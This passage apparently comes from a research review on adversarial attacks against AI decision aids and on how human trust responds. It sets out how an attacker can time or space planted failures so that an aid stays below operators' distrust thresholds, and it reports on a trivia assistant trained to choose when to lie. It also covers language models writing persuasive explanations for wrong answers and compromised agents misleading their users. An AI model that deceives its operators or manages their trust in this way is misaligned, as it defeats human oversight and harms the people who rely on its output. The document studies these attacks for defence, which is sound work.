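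Early failures may damage trust the most. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a paper on robots that make mistakes, cites earlier work in which trust fell most after the first failure and less after later ones. Similarly, Lebiere and colleagues' simulated operator reacted most to failures at the start of the session. The damage can also last. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), as few as five confident but wrong answers reduced people's trust over many later interactions. If the errors all concerned one type of input, people lost trust in the system on that type.

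Averages like these can make adjustment look smoother than it is. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people to estimate an AI system's accuracy after each of 30 answers. On average, people revised their estimates about half as much as Bayes' rule would require. The same researchers reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) and found that 67.3 per cent of the estimates had not moved at all, while those that did move changed by about as much as Bayes' rule required.

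People were more likely to report a change in trust after a bigger surprise. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that some people who reported no change may have changed their minds slightly without bothering to move the slider. Still, an attacker cannot count on each failure lowering trust by a fixed amount. Many failures may have no visible effect on a given operator, and then one may have a large effect.

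### One strike, early or late

In *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) work out when an attacker should make an aid fail. They first screened 9,275 papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make an AI model err, and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with the people using the system. When an operator is in charge, an attack succeeds only if the operator goes along with the model's wrong output, but most of the field assumes it has succeeded once the model is wrong.

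In a simplified form, their model has an operator who faces *n* tasks in a row and updates a score R after each one:

R(i+1) = α · R(i) + (1 − α) · d(i)

Here d(i) is how well the aid seemed to perform on task *i*, and α is the weight on the old score. The new score is a weighted mean of the old score and the latest performance. This is Gao and Lee's equation without the noise and with α in place of 1 − s. Fan and colleagues call R a reliance score, but it works like trust. It rises and falls with experience, and the operator relies on the aid whenever R is at or above a threshold.

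The harm from an attack is the average error over all *n* tasks. Let e(A) be the error on an attacked task where the operator follows the aid, e(M) the aid's normal error rate, and e(H) the operator's error rate working alone. The operator trusts the aid at the start, and the attacker can attack once.

1. If the attacker strikes on the first task, the operator follows the aid and the error is e(A). Trust then drops below the threshold, and the operator does the other n − 1 tasks alone. The average error is (e(A) + (n − 1) · e(H)) / n.
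2. If the attacker waits until the last task, the operator relies on the aid throughout. The first n − 1 tasks go as well as the aid normally performs, and the strike lands at the end. The average error is (e(A) + (n − 1) · e(M)) / n.

Suppose there are ten tasks, the aid is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the operator is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and an attacked task always goes wrong. If the attack comes on the first task and the operator then works without the aid, the expected error rate is (1 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.19. If it comes on the last task, after the operator has relied on the aid for the other nine, the rate is (1 + 9 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.28. If the aid is more accurate than the operator, the early attack causes more errors.

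| | Aid errs 20%, operator 10% | Aid errs 10%, operator 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Strike on the first task | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Strike on the last task | 0.28 | 0.19 |

Both strikes succeed because the operator already trusts the aid on the first task, so the late strike's greater harm in the first column does not come from trust built up over time. The two plans differ only in what happens on the other nine tasks. The late strike does more harm in the first column because the operator relies on an aid that is worse than they are for those nine tasks, while the early strike does more harm in the second column because the operator stops using an aid that is better than they are.

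In the first column, the early strike slightly lowers the average error, from 0.20 with no attack to 0.19, because the operator stops relying on a poor aid. In the second column, it raises the average error by 0.18, half from the strike itself and half from the nine tasks in which the operator needlessly distrusts the aid. Fan and colleagues assume in their main example that people are more accurate than the aid. But organisations usually buy aids that they expect to outperform unaided staff, so the second column, where the attacker gains more by making the operator give up on the aid, may be the more common case.

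The gap between the plans also depends on how long distrust lasts. Fan and colleagues assume a low α, which gives old experience little weight, so that one failure breaks trust. But an operator with a low α should also forgive quickly. With an α of 0.2, initial trust of 0.8, a threshold of 0.7, and scores of 0 for failures and 1 for successes, an early strike cuts trust to 0.16 and the next visible success raises it to 0.83. The operator therefore works alone on only one task, and the early strike scores 0.27 in the first column, almost the same as the late one.

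Fan and colleagues avoid this by assuming that an operator who distrusts the aid always judges its performance to be poor. That assumption fits an operator who has switched the aid off or stopped giving it credit, but not one who keeps watching it and notices when it is right.

### Hiding within ordinary unreliability

An attacker with time can strike repeatedly without losing the operator's trust. Fan and colleagues' simulation used a weight of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.7. With those values, and with successes again scored 1 and failures 0, four successes raise trust from 0.8 to 0.92, and a failure on the fifth task lowers it to 0.73. The next four successes raise it to 0.89, and the next failure lowers it to 0.71. If the aid keeps failing on every fifth task, trust settles into a cycle between about 0.88 and 0.7025 and never falls below the threshold.

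The spacing of failures matters as much as their number. If an aid fails once in every four tasks, the second failure breaks trust. Two failures in a row always break it, because they lower even complete trust to 0.8 and then to 0.64.

Operators who stop trusting an aid after two consecutive failures put an aid that no one has tampered with at a disadvantage. If it fails at random on 20 per cent of tasks, it has about a 27 per cent chance of failing twice in a row at least once in ten tasks, and would then lose the operator's trust. An attacker can keep that trust at the same failure rate by deliberately spacing the failures evenly, which also makes the aid look more dependable.

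However, an attacker rarely controls all of an aid's errors. If the aid already fails on one task in ten, the attacker can add fewer failures before operators stop trusting it, and an ordinary error just before or after a planted one would break their trust. The attacker's best target is therefore an aid that seldom fails, with operators who would tolerate more errors than it makes and might not notice if its error rate doubled.

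Within that allowance, the attacker can also choose which tasks go wrong. If one of five objects is hostile, an aid that misreads only that object has the same score as an aid that misreads only one of the harmless ones, and the operator in this model trusts them equally. A random audit of outputs would give the true failure rate, but that average would not show which failures were serious.

A long record of success gives even less protection against an aid that behaves perfectly until the decisive moment. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that someone has compromised an aid in this way. Before that moment, a compromised aid gives the same answers as a sound one, so each correct answer is equally likely from either. By Bayes' rule, the chance of compromise is still 1 per cent whether the aid has given five correct answers or 500. The record shows that the aid can do the task, but it contains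 no information about whether someone is waiting to misuse it.

### How well the model fits people

Fan and colleagues derived the results for one and two attacks by algebra, then simulated ten tasks with up to ten attacks. They did not test their model on people. Two attacks did the most harm in their main setting. Further attacks added nothing or made things worse for the attacker, because the simulated operator stopped relying on the aid.

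Both the algebra and the simulation favoured putting one of two strikes at the start and the other at the end. In the algebra, the second of two consecutive strikes is wasted because the operator has already stopped following the aid. With the error rates in the first column of the table, two strikes at the end score 0.27, slightly less than a single strike on the last task. Striking first and last scores 0.35 if trust recovers after a single task. But in the single-strike case, the same unattacked tasks left the operator distrustful to the end, so the two cases make incompatible assumptions about how the operator's trust recovers.

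The algebra also assumes a low weight on old trust, while the simulation uses 0.8, which can change the result. With a weight of 0.8, eight visible successes raise trust from 0.8 to 0.97. A strike on the ninth task lowers it only to 0.77, so the operator still relies on the aid when the second strike comes on the tenth, and both strikes succeed.

The simulated advantage of separate strikes may also depend on a coincidence in the numbers. When Fan and colleagues compared two-strike plans, they scored the aid's performance at 0.3 on attacked tasks and 0.7 on the rest. If nothing else influences trust, a strike on the first task lowers it from 0.8 to 0.70 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), which is exactly the threshold for using the aid, and later scores of 0.7 keep it there. An operator with a slightly higher threshold would never have gone back to the aid.

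Results from the memory experiment can be used to estimate roughly how much weight real people might give to old trust. Trust there averaged about 70 points at the end, so a failure that scored 0 would be 70 points away and a success that scored 100 would be 30 points away. On average, trust fell by 4.3 points after a failure and rose by 1.6 after a success, or about 6 and 5 per cent of those distances. These figures imply a weight on old trust of about 0.94 or 0.95, which is high. At 0.94, an operator's trust that started at 0.8 would fall below 0.7 only after three failures in a row.

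The estimate also suggests that one reason failures move trust more than successes do is that high trust has further to fall than to rise. At a trust level of 70, a simple average with equal weights would have made failures move trust about 2.3 times as much as successes, and the observed ratio was about 2.7. People may still give failures some extra weight, but perhaps less than one would infer from the raw numbers.

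A picture-memory game is a poor guide to how people react when a failure frightens them. In Smith and colleagues' study, nearly all the pilots who obeyed a false terrain alarm the first time disregarded it the second time, which is closer to the low weight in the algebra. The weight probably varies with how serious the failure is and how well the operator can judge it, so an attacker could not rely on a published value.

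Fan and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including the fixed update rule and the focus on a single operator. Their general point is that an attacker who provokes failures too often may lead the operator to stop using the aid, and so lose all further influence. This doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Whether abandoning the aid helps the team depends on how good the operator is without it.

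### Making a good aid look bad

An attacker who wants to create unjustified distrust needs errors that the operator will notice. Repeated false alarms can create it, but fewer errors may be enough if they contradict something the operator is sure of. Lu, Li and colleagues, in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, tested this idea in 2023 with 225 people recruited online.

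The participants identified birds in photographs, choosing among nine species. They gave an answer, saw the classification of an AI model that was normally 96 per cent accurate, and then gave a final answer. In the first 16 tasks, the researchers altered five of the images so that the model got them wrong. They picked the five at random for some participants, and for others they picked images on which people tend to feel sure of their own answers. The last ten tasks contained no attacks, and the model was right on all of them, so any reluctance to follow it was unjustified.

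People who had seen the model fail on images they were likely to be sure about relied on it less in the last ten tasks than people who had seen random failures (p = 0.031). The effect was small, with the timing of the attacks explaining about 2 per cent of the variation between people. The first group also reported slightly less trust, but the difference was marginal (p = 0.07). It made no detectable difference whether the model's wrong answer was a random species or the one it rated least like the bird in the picture.

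The result is weaker than it first appears because the measure of reliance counted every task on which a participant's final answer matched the model's, including those where the two had agreed from the start. The groups did not differ significantly on a stricter measure, which counted how often participants switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. Every group also experienced five attacks, so the comparison shows the effect of choosing the images but not how much harm the attacks did compared with no attacks.

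The mechanism is still plausible. Operators who cannot check an output can compare it with their own opinion, which is most informative when they are confident. Earlier work by two of the same researchers had found that people use this agreement to judge a model. An aid that misidentifies an obvious sparrow seems incompetent, while an error on an obscure bird may go unnoticed. But operators most need help with the obscure cases, and an aid can be excellent at those even while an attacker makes it fail on easy ones.

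A larger and newer experiment gives less support to the idea that errors on easy tasks reduce trust more than errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams. It got one, three or five wrong, either among the simplest diagrams or among the most complex. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned 50 cents. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

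Anthis and colleagues had predicted that easy errors would matter more. People did lower their general expectations of AI more after seeing easy errors, but this barely affected what they would pay. A difference between the two experiments might explain the results. Lu and colleagues' participants had just committed to an answer when the model contradicted it, while Anthis and colleagues' participants only watched the tool work and guessed whether it would succeed. An error may hurt trust more when it contradicts a judgement the operator has already made, though neither study tested this directly.

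The bids also show that people don't always abandon an AI tool after seeing it err, contrary to what research on algorithm aversion might suggest. The average bid fell by less than a quarter when the share of errors rose from 10 to 50 per cent. An attacker might therefore fail to drive operators away with only a few visible failures.

Distrust can also spread from one task to another. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people used the same system for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and its accuracy differed between the three. For every 10 points higher that people estimated its accuracy at the end of one task, they estimated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Loss of confidence should carry over in the same way, so an attacker might discredit an aid on a minor, unprotected task and reduce its use on an important one.

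*When AI Persuades* reports a different pattern, in which trust on each task depended mainly on the explanation given for that task and carried over very little to the next. The two results may be compatible. Biswas and colleagues asked people about the system's accuracy before they had seen it attempt the new task, when they had only its past performance to go on. People who also have a persuasive explanation to judge may pay less attention to the record. If so, a bad record protects operators least when the aid can give persuasive explanations.

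### An assistant that learned when to lie

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker that adjusted to the people it was deceiving. Twenty-five teams of three students each played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, the players answered a question individually, saw the assistant's answer and discussed it. Each player then divided points among the three players and the assistant according to how much they trusted each one's answer. The team scored the points it had placed on correct answers, then learned the correct answer.

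For the first ten rounds, the assistant was honest and right 75 per cent of the time. In each of the other 15, it decided whether to answer truthfully or mislead the team, based on a prediction of how the players' trust would change. The prediction came from a psychological model that counts an assistant's successes and failures in 12 teams, and from a neural network trained on data from human players in the other 13.

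The teams scored less per round on average under both attackers than in the first ten rounds. The drop was statistically significant for the neural network (p < 0.01) but not for the psychological model (p = 0.12). The neural network also did significantly more damage than the psychological model (p < 0.05). It had predicted the players' allocation of points more accurately, which suggests that an attacker gains from knowing how its targets actually behave. According to the abstract of the version of *Learning to Lie* that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, the psychological model's predictions were not much less accurate.

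As the game went on, the players gave fewer points to the neural-network attacker's answers, although they did not learn to give more to their best teammate. By then, they had already lost points because of the assistant. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that people learn to distrust an unreliable assistant, but too late to prevent significant harm.

No team played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant, so some of the fall in scores could have come from tiredness or from a change in the questions, since the teams chose how difficult their questions were. Neither would easily explain why one attacker did more harm than the other. Only a dozen or so teams faced each attacker, and the students answering trivia questions had none of the pressure or training of an operations room.

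Musaffar and colleagues also tested language models in place of the human judges. They replayed the games to several models, without the trivia questions, and asked them to divide the points. The models did about as well as the students overall, and their scores also fell significantly under attack. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

A model is more likely to detect hostile behaviour if it examines a longer period. In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, a follow-up using the same 25 teams, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) gave language models the players' chats, answers and point allocations, and asked whether the assistant was hostile. Given ten rounds, the best models were right about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Given a single round, every model without special training judged the assistant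 harmless every time.

A small model trained on 50 sample rounds caught every hostile round but also flagged some honest ones. The researchers got the best results, about 78 per cent accuracy, by waiting for three suspicious rounds before calling the assistant hostile. The paper is inconsistent about whether the models could see the correct answers, which would make the task much easier. The researchers also did not test the models against an attacker trying to evade detection. Still, the contrast between one round and ten makes sense, because a single wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake and only a pattern of them can show that someone is choosing them.

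### How much an attacker can observe

These attackers knew a great deal about their targets. Fan and colleagues assume the attacker knows how the operator updates trust and where the threshold lies. Lu and colleagues had full access to the model they attacked, and they recruited 179 people in advance to find out which birds people were sure about. The trivia assistant was part of the team, read every answer and learned after each round who had been right.

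Few real attackers could match that. An outsider might see what operators do, as the researchers aboard the White Rose of Drachs saw the crew steer back towards the line. But actions reveal reliance more clearly than trust. A crew that doubts an aid can act just like one that trusts it until the next failure, when the doubtful crew is more likely to stop following it.

Lu and colleagues also designed a program that estimates a person's hidden trust from their behaviour and uses the estimate to time each attack. It did better than fixed schedules on datasets of human behaviour, which is evidence that an attacker can infer something useful about trust without asking anyone. The program still needs a record of the person's decisions, which an outsider may never get.

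Musaffar and colleagues doubt that their attack would work outside the laboratory, calling it "largely ineffective in real-world scenarios". The attack relies on quick and accurate information about who was right. In much real work, that information arrives late, or people disagree about it. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was correct, and a grid operator who prevents a blackout may never know whether the recommended action was necessary.

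Poor feedback also hampers the defenders, probably more than it hampers the attacker. The attacker knows which outputs are false because he falsified them, and lacks only information about how the operators react. The operators don't know which outputs are false. Players in the trivia game learned the right answer after every round and still reacted too slowly, and without those answers they would have had little reason to react at all.

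An attacker needs much less information for the cruder choices. Deciding whether to strike early or wait mainly requires knowing whether the aid or the unaided operator is more accurate, which a manufacturer's tests or a published evaluation might reveal. An attacker may also be able to guess which cases operators find easy without a pilot study, since nearly everyone can identify a clear picture of a common object. Spacing failures so that trust stays just above a threshold requires far more information. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold has to leave a margin above it, and so causes fewer failures.

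Slow feedback especially hinders an attacker who wants operators to abandon a good aid, because the operators must learn of its errors soon. The attacker therefore needs conspicuous failures, which are also the most likely to prompt an investigation.

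## Misleading explanations and compromised AI assistants

An explanation can give an operator evidence about the current case, which an aid's track record cannot. If an aid recommends a drug and gives the patient's age, 17, as the main reason, a nurse who can see that the patient is about 70 will reject the recommendation, however often the aid has been right before. The nurse doesn't need to know which drug would be correct. People can often spot a bad reason more easily than a wrong answer. Making a good case for something false also used to take some skill.

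Language models make misleading explanations much easier to produce. A model can write a fluent justification for any answer it is instructed to give, and a wrong answer takes no more effort to justify than a right one.

A misleading explanation harms the operator in much the same way as a forged confidence display. Suppose an aid is right 80 per cent of the time, and the operator finds its explanations convincing for 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. An answer with a convincing explanation is then right about 92 per cent of the time. If explanations for wrong answers become just as convincing, that figure falls to 80 per cent, the aid's overall accuracy, which the operator already knew. The explanation no longer helps the operator tell right answers from wrong ones, but it may still make the operator surer of the answer.

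Researchers were studying misleading explanations before language models could write them. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) examined the simplified explanations people use to understand "black box" classifiers, whose workings they cannot inspect. An explanation can closely match a classifier's outputs and still hide its biases. For example, if a lending model relies on ethnicity, and ethnicity is closely tied to neighbourhood, an explanation that mentions only neighbourhood will fit most of the model's decisions. In a study with domain experts, Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that misleading explanations could lead people to trust a problematic classifier. Those explanations followed a fixed format, whereas a language model can write a new one for each answer and then defend it in conversation.

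### How well models argue for wrong answers

Wrong answers still seem somewhat harder to defend than right ones, but perhaps less so for models than for people. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, a person or a language model (GPT-5) argued for an assigned answer to a reasoning question against someone who had chosen the other answer. On the final question, human persuaders succeeded 65 per cent of the time when their answer was right and 33 per cent when it was wrong. The model succeeded 78 per cent of the time when its answer was right and 63 per cent when it was wrong. The success rate for wrong answers was therefore about half lower for humans and a fifth lower for the model, but the difference between those drops was not statistically significant.

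The human persuaders did worst, at 26 per cent, when they had to defend a wrong answer they had earlier rejected. They may have run out of arguments or sounded unconvinced.

Another of these experiments compared an argument with a bare answer. At the end, an AI assistant pushed each of 420 participants towards the wrong answer to the question they had been most confidently right about, with an average confidence of 95 per cent. A one-line message naming the wrong answer changed the minds of 17 per cent, while a conversation of up to five minutes changed the minds of 42 per cent, so the argument itself had a large effect.

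People also had trouble recognising deception. In the first experiment, some participants dealt with an always-wrong assistant that had instructions to mislead them. They knew from the feedback that it was often wrong, but when they rated two possible reasons on a seven-point scale, they gave 5.7 to accidental error and 5.9 to instructions to mislead them. An operator who mistakes sabotage for ordinary error may report a fault and keep using the aid for everything else.

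Deceptive explanations may persuade better than honest ones because whoever writes them can invent the evidence. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues, which found deceptive explanations more persuasive than accurate explanations or no explanation. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports its main result in its title. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for it or against it. Beliefs about conspiracies are very different from an operator's decisions, but in both cases people have to judge an argument without being able to check the facts behind it.

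### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

*When AI Persuades*, by Shutong Fan, Lan Zhang and Xiaoyong Yuan, treats the explanation itself as the thing to attack. In an adversarial explanation attack, the attacker leaves the model, the question and the displayed answer alone. The attacker changes only the explanation, so that people go on trusting an answer that is wrong. The researchers measure the effect by the trust miscalibration gap:

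gap = average trust in wrong answers with adversarial explanations − average trust in right answers with benign explanations

If people can tell right answers from wrong ones, the gap is well below zero. At zero, they trust both equally, and above zero, they trust the wrong answers more.

The experiment had 205 participants from an American university and an online work platform. Each saw 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to law, each with an AI's answer and usually a few sentences of explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. The language model Llama 3.3 wrote explanations supporting whichever answer the researchers gave it. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose a reason for their rating.

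| Reason for the rating | Share of ratings (wrong / right answers) | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65% / 65% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 20% / 25% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| General attitude to AI | 14% / 11% | 4.03 | 3.98 |
| All ratings | 100% | 4.4 | 4.8 |

Where people judged by the explanation, the gap was only −0.06. Where they used their own knowledge, it was −1.29.

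The researchers conclude that knowledge can make people less accepting of adversarial explanations, but the table suggests a more limited benefit. People who used their own knowledge trusted wrong answers almost as much (4.47) as people who judged by the explanation (4.53), presumably because some of what they felt sure of was false. Their knowledge mainly raised their trust in right answers.

Difficulty mattered a great deal. GPT-4o, another language model, had graded the questions.

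| Difficulty | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| High | 4.73 | 4.53 |

People were fairly good at doubting wrong answers to easy questions. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. The researchers suggest that people rely more on the explanation when they are less sure of themselves. The questions may also have contributed, because examiners write tempting wrong options for hard tests.

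Trust was also higher for wrong answers than for right ones in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76) and in business (5.07 against 4.56). In mathematics, law and history, it was at least a point lower for wrong answers.

The most persuasive explanations resembled expert advice. Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and formal proofs worked about as well in mathematics. A neutral tone generally raised trust more than flattery or sympathy. Analogies helped in subjects that call for interpretation, such as politics and business, while tables, highlighting and other visual emphasis mattered mainly in mathematics. The two most persuasive combinations both paired citations with a neutral tone. Their exact ranking means little because there were 126 possible combinations and an average of only about 45 ratings of wrong answers for each. The advantage of citations is more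 believable because it appeared in so many subjects.

### Problems with the comparison

Among people who judged by the explanation, the extra trust in right answers was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.18). This does not prove that the two averages are equal, but any real difference was probably less than a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale.

How those people were selected is a bigger problem. Participants gave their reasons after seeing the answer, so anyone who recognised an error could say they had used their own knowledge, which removed that rating from the explanation group. The remaining ratings came disproportionately from people who had noticed nothing wrong, so it is not surprising that they trusted both kinds of answer alike.

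In *When AI Persuades*, people trusted wrong answers 0.37 points less than right ones across all ratings. The paper reports a positive gap, but by its own definition (trust in wrong answers minus trust in right ones), the average gap was negative. It was positive only in some conditions, such as hard questions. A difference of 0.37 points still gives little protection to an operator who has to decide whether to act.

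The study also can't show how much the deliberate persuasion contributed to people's trust in wrong answers, because it didn't test wrong answers with fluent explanations that weren't designed to persuade. Its formal definition gives the benign explanations no persuasive framing, but according to its description of the experiment, right and wrong answers used the same template. So either only correctness varied, or framing and correctness varied together, and neither design isolates the effect of framing.

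People rated how much they trusted the explanation, but they did not have to act on their ratings. Self-reported trust does not reliably predict what people do.

### Explanations written in good faith

Two experiments that recorded people's decisions suggest that fluent explanations can increase acceptance of wrong answers even when nobody intends to deceive. Marusich and colleagues, led from a US Army laboratory, had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

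People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but their accuracy did not improve. They seem to have followed both right and wrong predictions more often. Extremely persuasive explanations added nothing and slowed people down. That fits the success of the neutral tone in *When AI Persuades* and suggests that an attacker would gain little from heavy rhetoric.

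*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used science and mathematics problems that participants could follow but mostly could not solve. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. The table shows four of the five groups, each with 25 participants.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
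|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, one-sided explanations arguing for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by about 4. The explanations therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones a little, although Palod and colleagues call them persuasive but not informative. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 4-point rise could easily be chance.

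This is some evidence against the idea that a model's reasons are equally good for right and wrong answers. But these explanations were not designed to mislead, and they sometimes revealed the model's failures. When people found the full reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent of the answers, and 67 per cent of their judgements were correct. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87 per cent, and only 56 per cent of their judgements were correct. People apparently took muddled reasoning as a warning that an answer might be wrong. An attacker who controlled the explanation could make the reasoning coherent without correcting the answer.

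### Assistants that turn on their users

Besides making recommendations, many AI assistants now read documents, remember earlier tasks, send emails and use other software. Developers often call these assistants agents. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) study what they call agent-mediated deception, in which an attacker compromises an assistant and the assistant then misleads the person it works for. The attacker can compromise the assistant through the data it reads, its memory or its tools.

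An assistant that draws on a corrupted source may still be working as its designers intended, much as the yacht's GPS receiver correctly processed counterfeit signals. Asking it to justify a recommendation is a poor check, because its reasons may come from the same source. They can be detailed and consistent with the recommendation and still be wrong.

Li and colleagues contrast this with phishing. A phishing message arrives uninvited, which gives the recipient a reason to be suspicious, whereas users have asked for an assistant's output and are waiting to use it. Li and colleagues write that the user's question shifts from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?" The output also usually lacks signs that might give away a phishing message, such as an unfamiliar sender or an unexpected request. The argument is plausible, but the study did not include phishing messages for comparison, so it can't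 show which kind of deception people miss more often.

To test how people respond, Li and colleagues built HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace with realistic documents and a working email program. Their 303 participants were mostly well educated, and 87 per cent used AI frequently or every day. Each used an assistant based on GPT-4o for three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report or comparing taxi fares. Every task included an attack. One assistant favoured an undeserving candidate, another reported a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed, and a third overstated a taxi firm's price so that its competitor looked cheaper.

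Beforehand, 97 per cent of participants had at least moderate trust in AI to complete tasks accurately, and about three-quarters said they often or always checked its output. Three-quarters were also confident that they could spot problems. The more confident participants noticed 8.0 per cent of attacks, about the same share as the less confident, who noticed 8.9 per cent.

### Noticing an attack and identifying it

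The study counted 8.6 per cent of participants as noticing a problem because they answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether they had seen anything "unusual or questionable" in the assistant's output. Those participants also described what they had noticed in their own words, and 2.7 per cent of all participants correctly identified the attack. About two-thirds of those who sensed a problem could not say what it was.

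Both figures come from the group that saw only a general disclaimer at the start. Two other groups had stronger warnings and noticed more, which brought the overall rate of noticing to 14.1 per cent. The paper gives the size of the disclaimer group as 101 people in the text but 183 in the tables.

Li and colleagues describe the 8.6 per cent figure as a share of participants, but it is probably a share of tasks. They count 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 per cent, as having perceived an attack. That is about twice the overall rate of 14.1 per cent, as would be expected if each person did three tasks and needed to notice only one attack to be counted. On that reading, the results are still poor, but saying that "only 8.6 per cent of people notice" would overstate the problem.

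The lower figure also comes from a demanding test, since a recruiter who distrusts a strange ranking and rereads the applications is protected without knowing how the attack worked. But someone who answers "unsure" may still use the output. Neither figure measures how many people made a harmful decision.

The experiment had no group with an honest assistant, so it is unclear how often people would have called normal output questionable. Some of the 8.6 per cent may reflect vague doubts unrelated to the attack. The rates for individual tasks give some support to this. In the disclaimer group, people noticed something 9.3 per cent of the time when the attack leaked private information by email and deleted the evidence, which left little to see. They noticed something only 6.3 per cent of the time when it put an odd spelling in a cover letter, which anyone who read the letter could see. But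 some people may have seen the spelling and thought it too trivial to report.

Li and colleagues also argue that people knew which tasks were risky but did not act on that knowledge. Participants rated the attack on the medical report as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3 per cent of the time. But in the sample questionnaire, participants read about the manipulation before rating how severe such a problem would be. The rating therefore shows that people understood the danger once it was pointed out, but it is little evidence of what they had in mind while working.

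### Experts and other users

Technical expertise did not seem to help. In the disclaimer group, IT professionals and experienced programmers noticed 6.8 per cent of attacks, compared with 9.6 per cent for other users. On one programming task, no expert noticed the attack, while 8.1 per cent of the others did. On another, 9.1 per cent of experts and 13.5 per cent of the others noticed it.

Li and colleagues suggest that experts used their knowledge to judge the quality of the output but assumed that the process behind it was sound. A programmer who sees competent coding advice may have less reason to ask where it came from. Something similar may have happened in the 1998 flight-simulator experiment, where more experienced pilots were less likely to notice failures that the automation did not flag.

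The groups are too small to establish that experts do worse. The tables list 69 experts and 114 other users in the disclaimer group. Even if each person's three tasks count as separate observations, chance would produce an overall difference this large about a quarter of the time. The experts were also specialists in computing, so their results don't directly show how well doctors would judge a medical report or recruiters a shortlist. The safer conclusion is that knowing a subject, or computers, is not enough to detect a compromised assistant.

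Two studies give contradictory results on education and age. In HAT-Lab, people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed fewer attacks than people with less education (4.6 against 10.7 per cent), and those aged 35 or over noticed fewer than younger people (5.5 against 9.4 per cent). In *When AI Persuades*, graduates were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people without a degree, and the youngest group did worst. The difference in tasks may explain the contradiction, because general knowledge helps with exam questions but may not help someone notice that an assistant has quietly changed a taxi fare. An organisation could not rely on either result to choose operators who are hard to deceive.

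Missing an attack can also make the next one easier. HAT-Lab participants who had not noticed anything wrong often said afterwards that they trusted AI more than before. From their point of view, the assistant had just completed three tasks without a problem.

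## Whether training and suspicion protect operators

Teaching operators to be more suspicious is an obvious remedy when they miss attacks on an aid, because suspicion can lead them to check output that an attacker has forged. But suspicion also slows decisions, and an enemy may encourage it to keep operators from using a good aid. The value of training depends on whether operators become better at spotting attacks or just less willing to use the aid.

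### Suspicion and distrust

*The Construct of State-Level Suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014) defines suspicion as simultaneously being uncertain, thinking harder than usual (for example, by looking for other explanations when something doesn't fit), and perceiving that someone may intend harm. A suspicious operator has not yet decided whether the aid's output is right.

An operator who distrusts an aid expects it to fail, but may not suspect tampering. A pilot, for example, can distrust a worn-out sensor without thinking that anyone has touched it. An operator can also suspect tampering with an aid that has never made a mistake. According to Bobko and colleagues, trust inhibits suspicion and distrust can trigger it. An attacker who lets an aid perform well for months may therefore arouse less suspicion than one who makes it fail conspicuously.

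The difference can affect which outputs an operator checks. Suppose an aid gives 200 outputs, ten of which matter a great deal to an enemy. The aid gets ten of the 200 wrong, and the operator has time to check 20. The table shows how many of the errors the operator would catch on average.

| Where the errors fall | 20 checks at random | The ten important outputs and ten others |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 1 |
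| On the ten important outputs | 1 | 10 |

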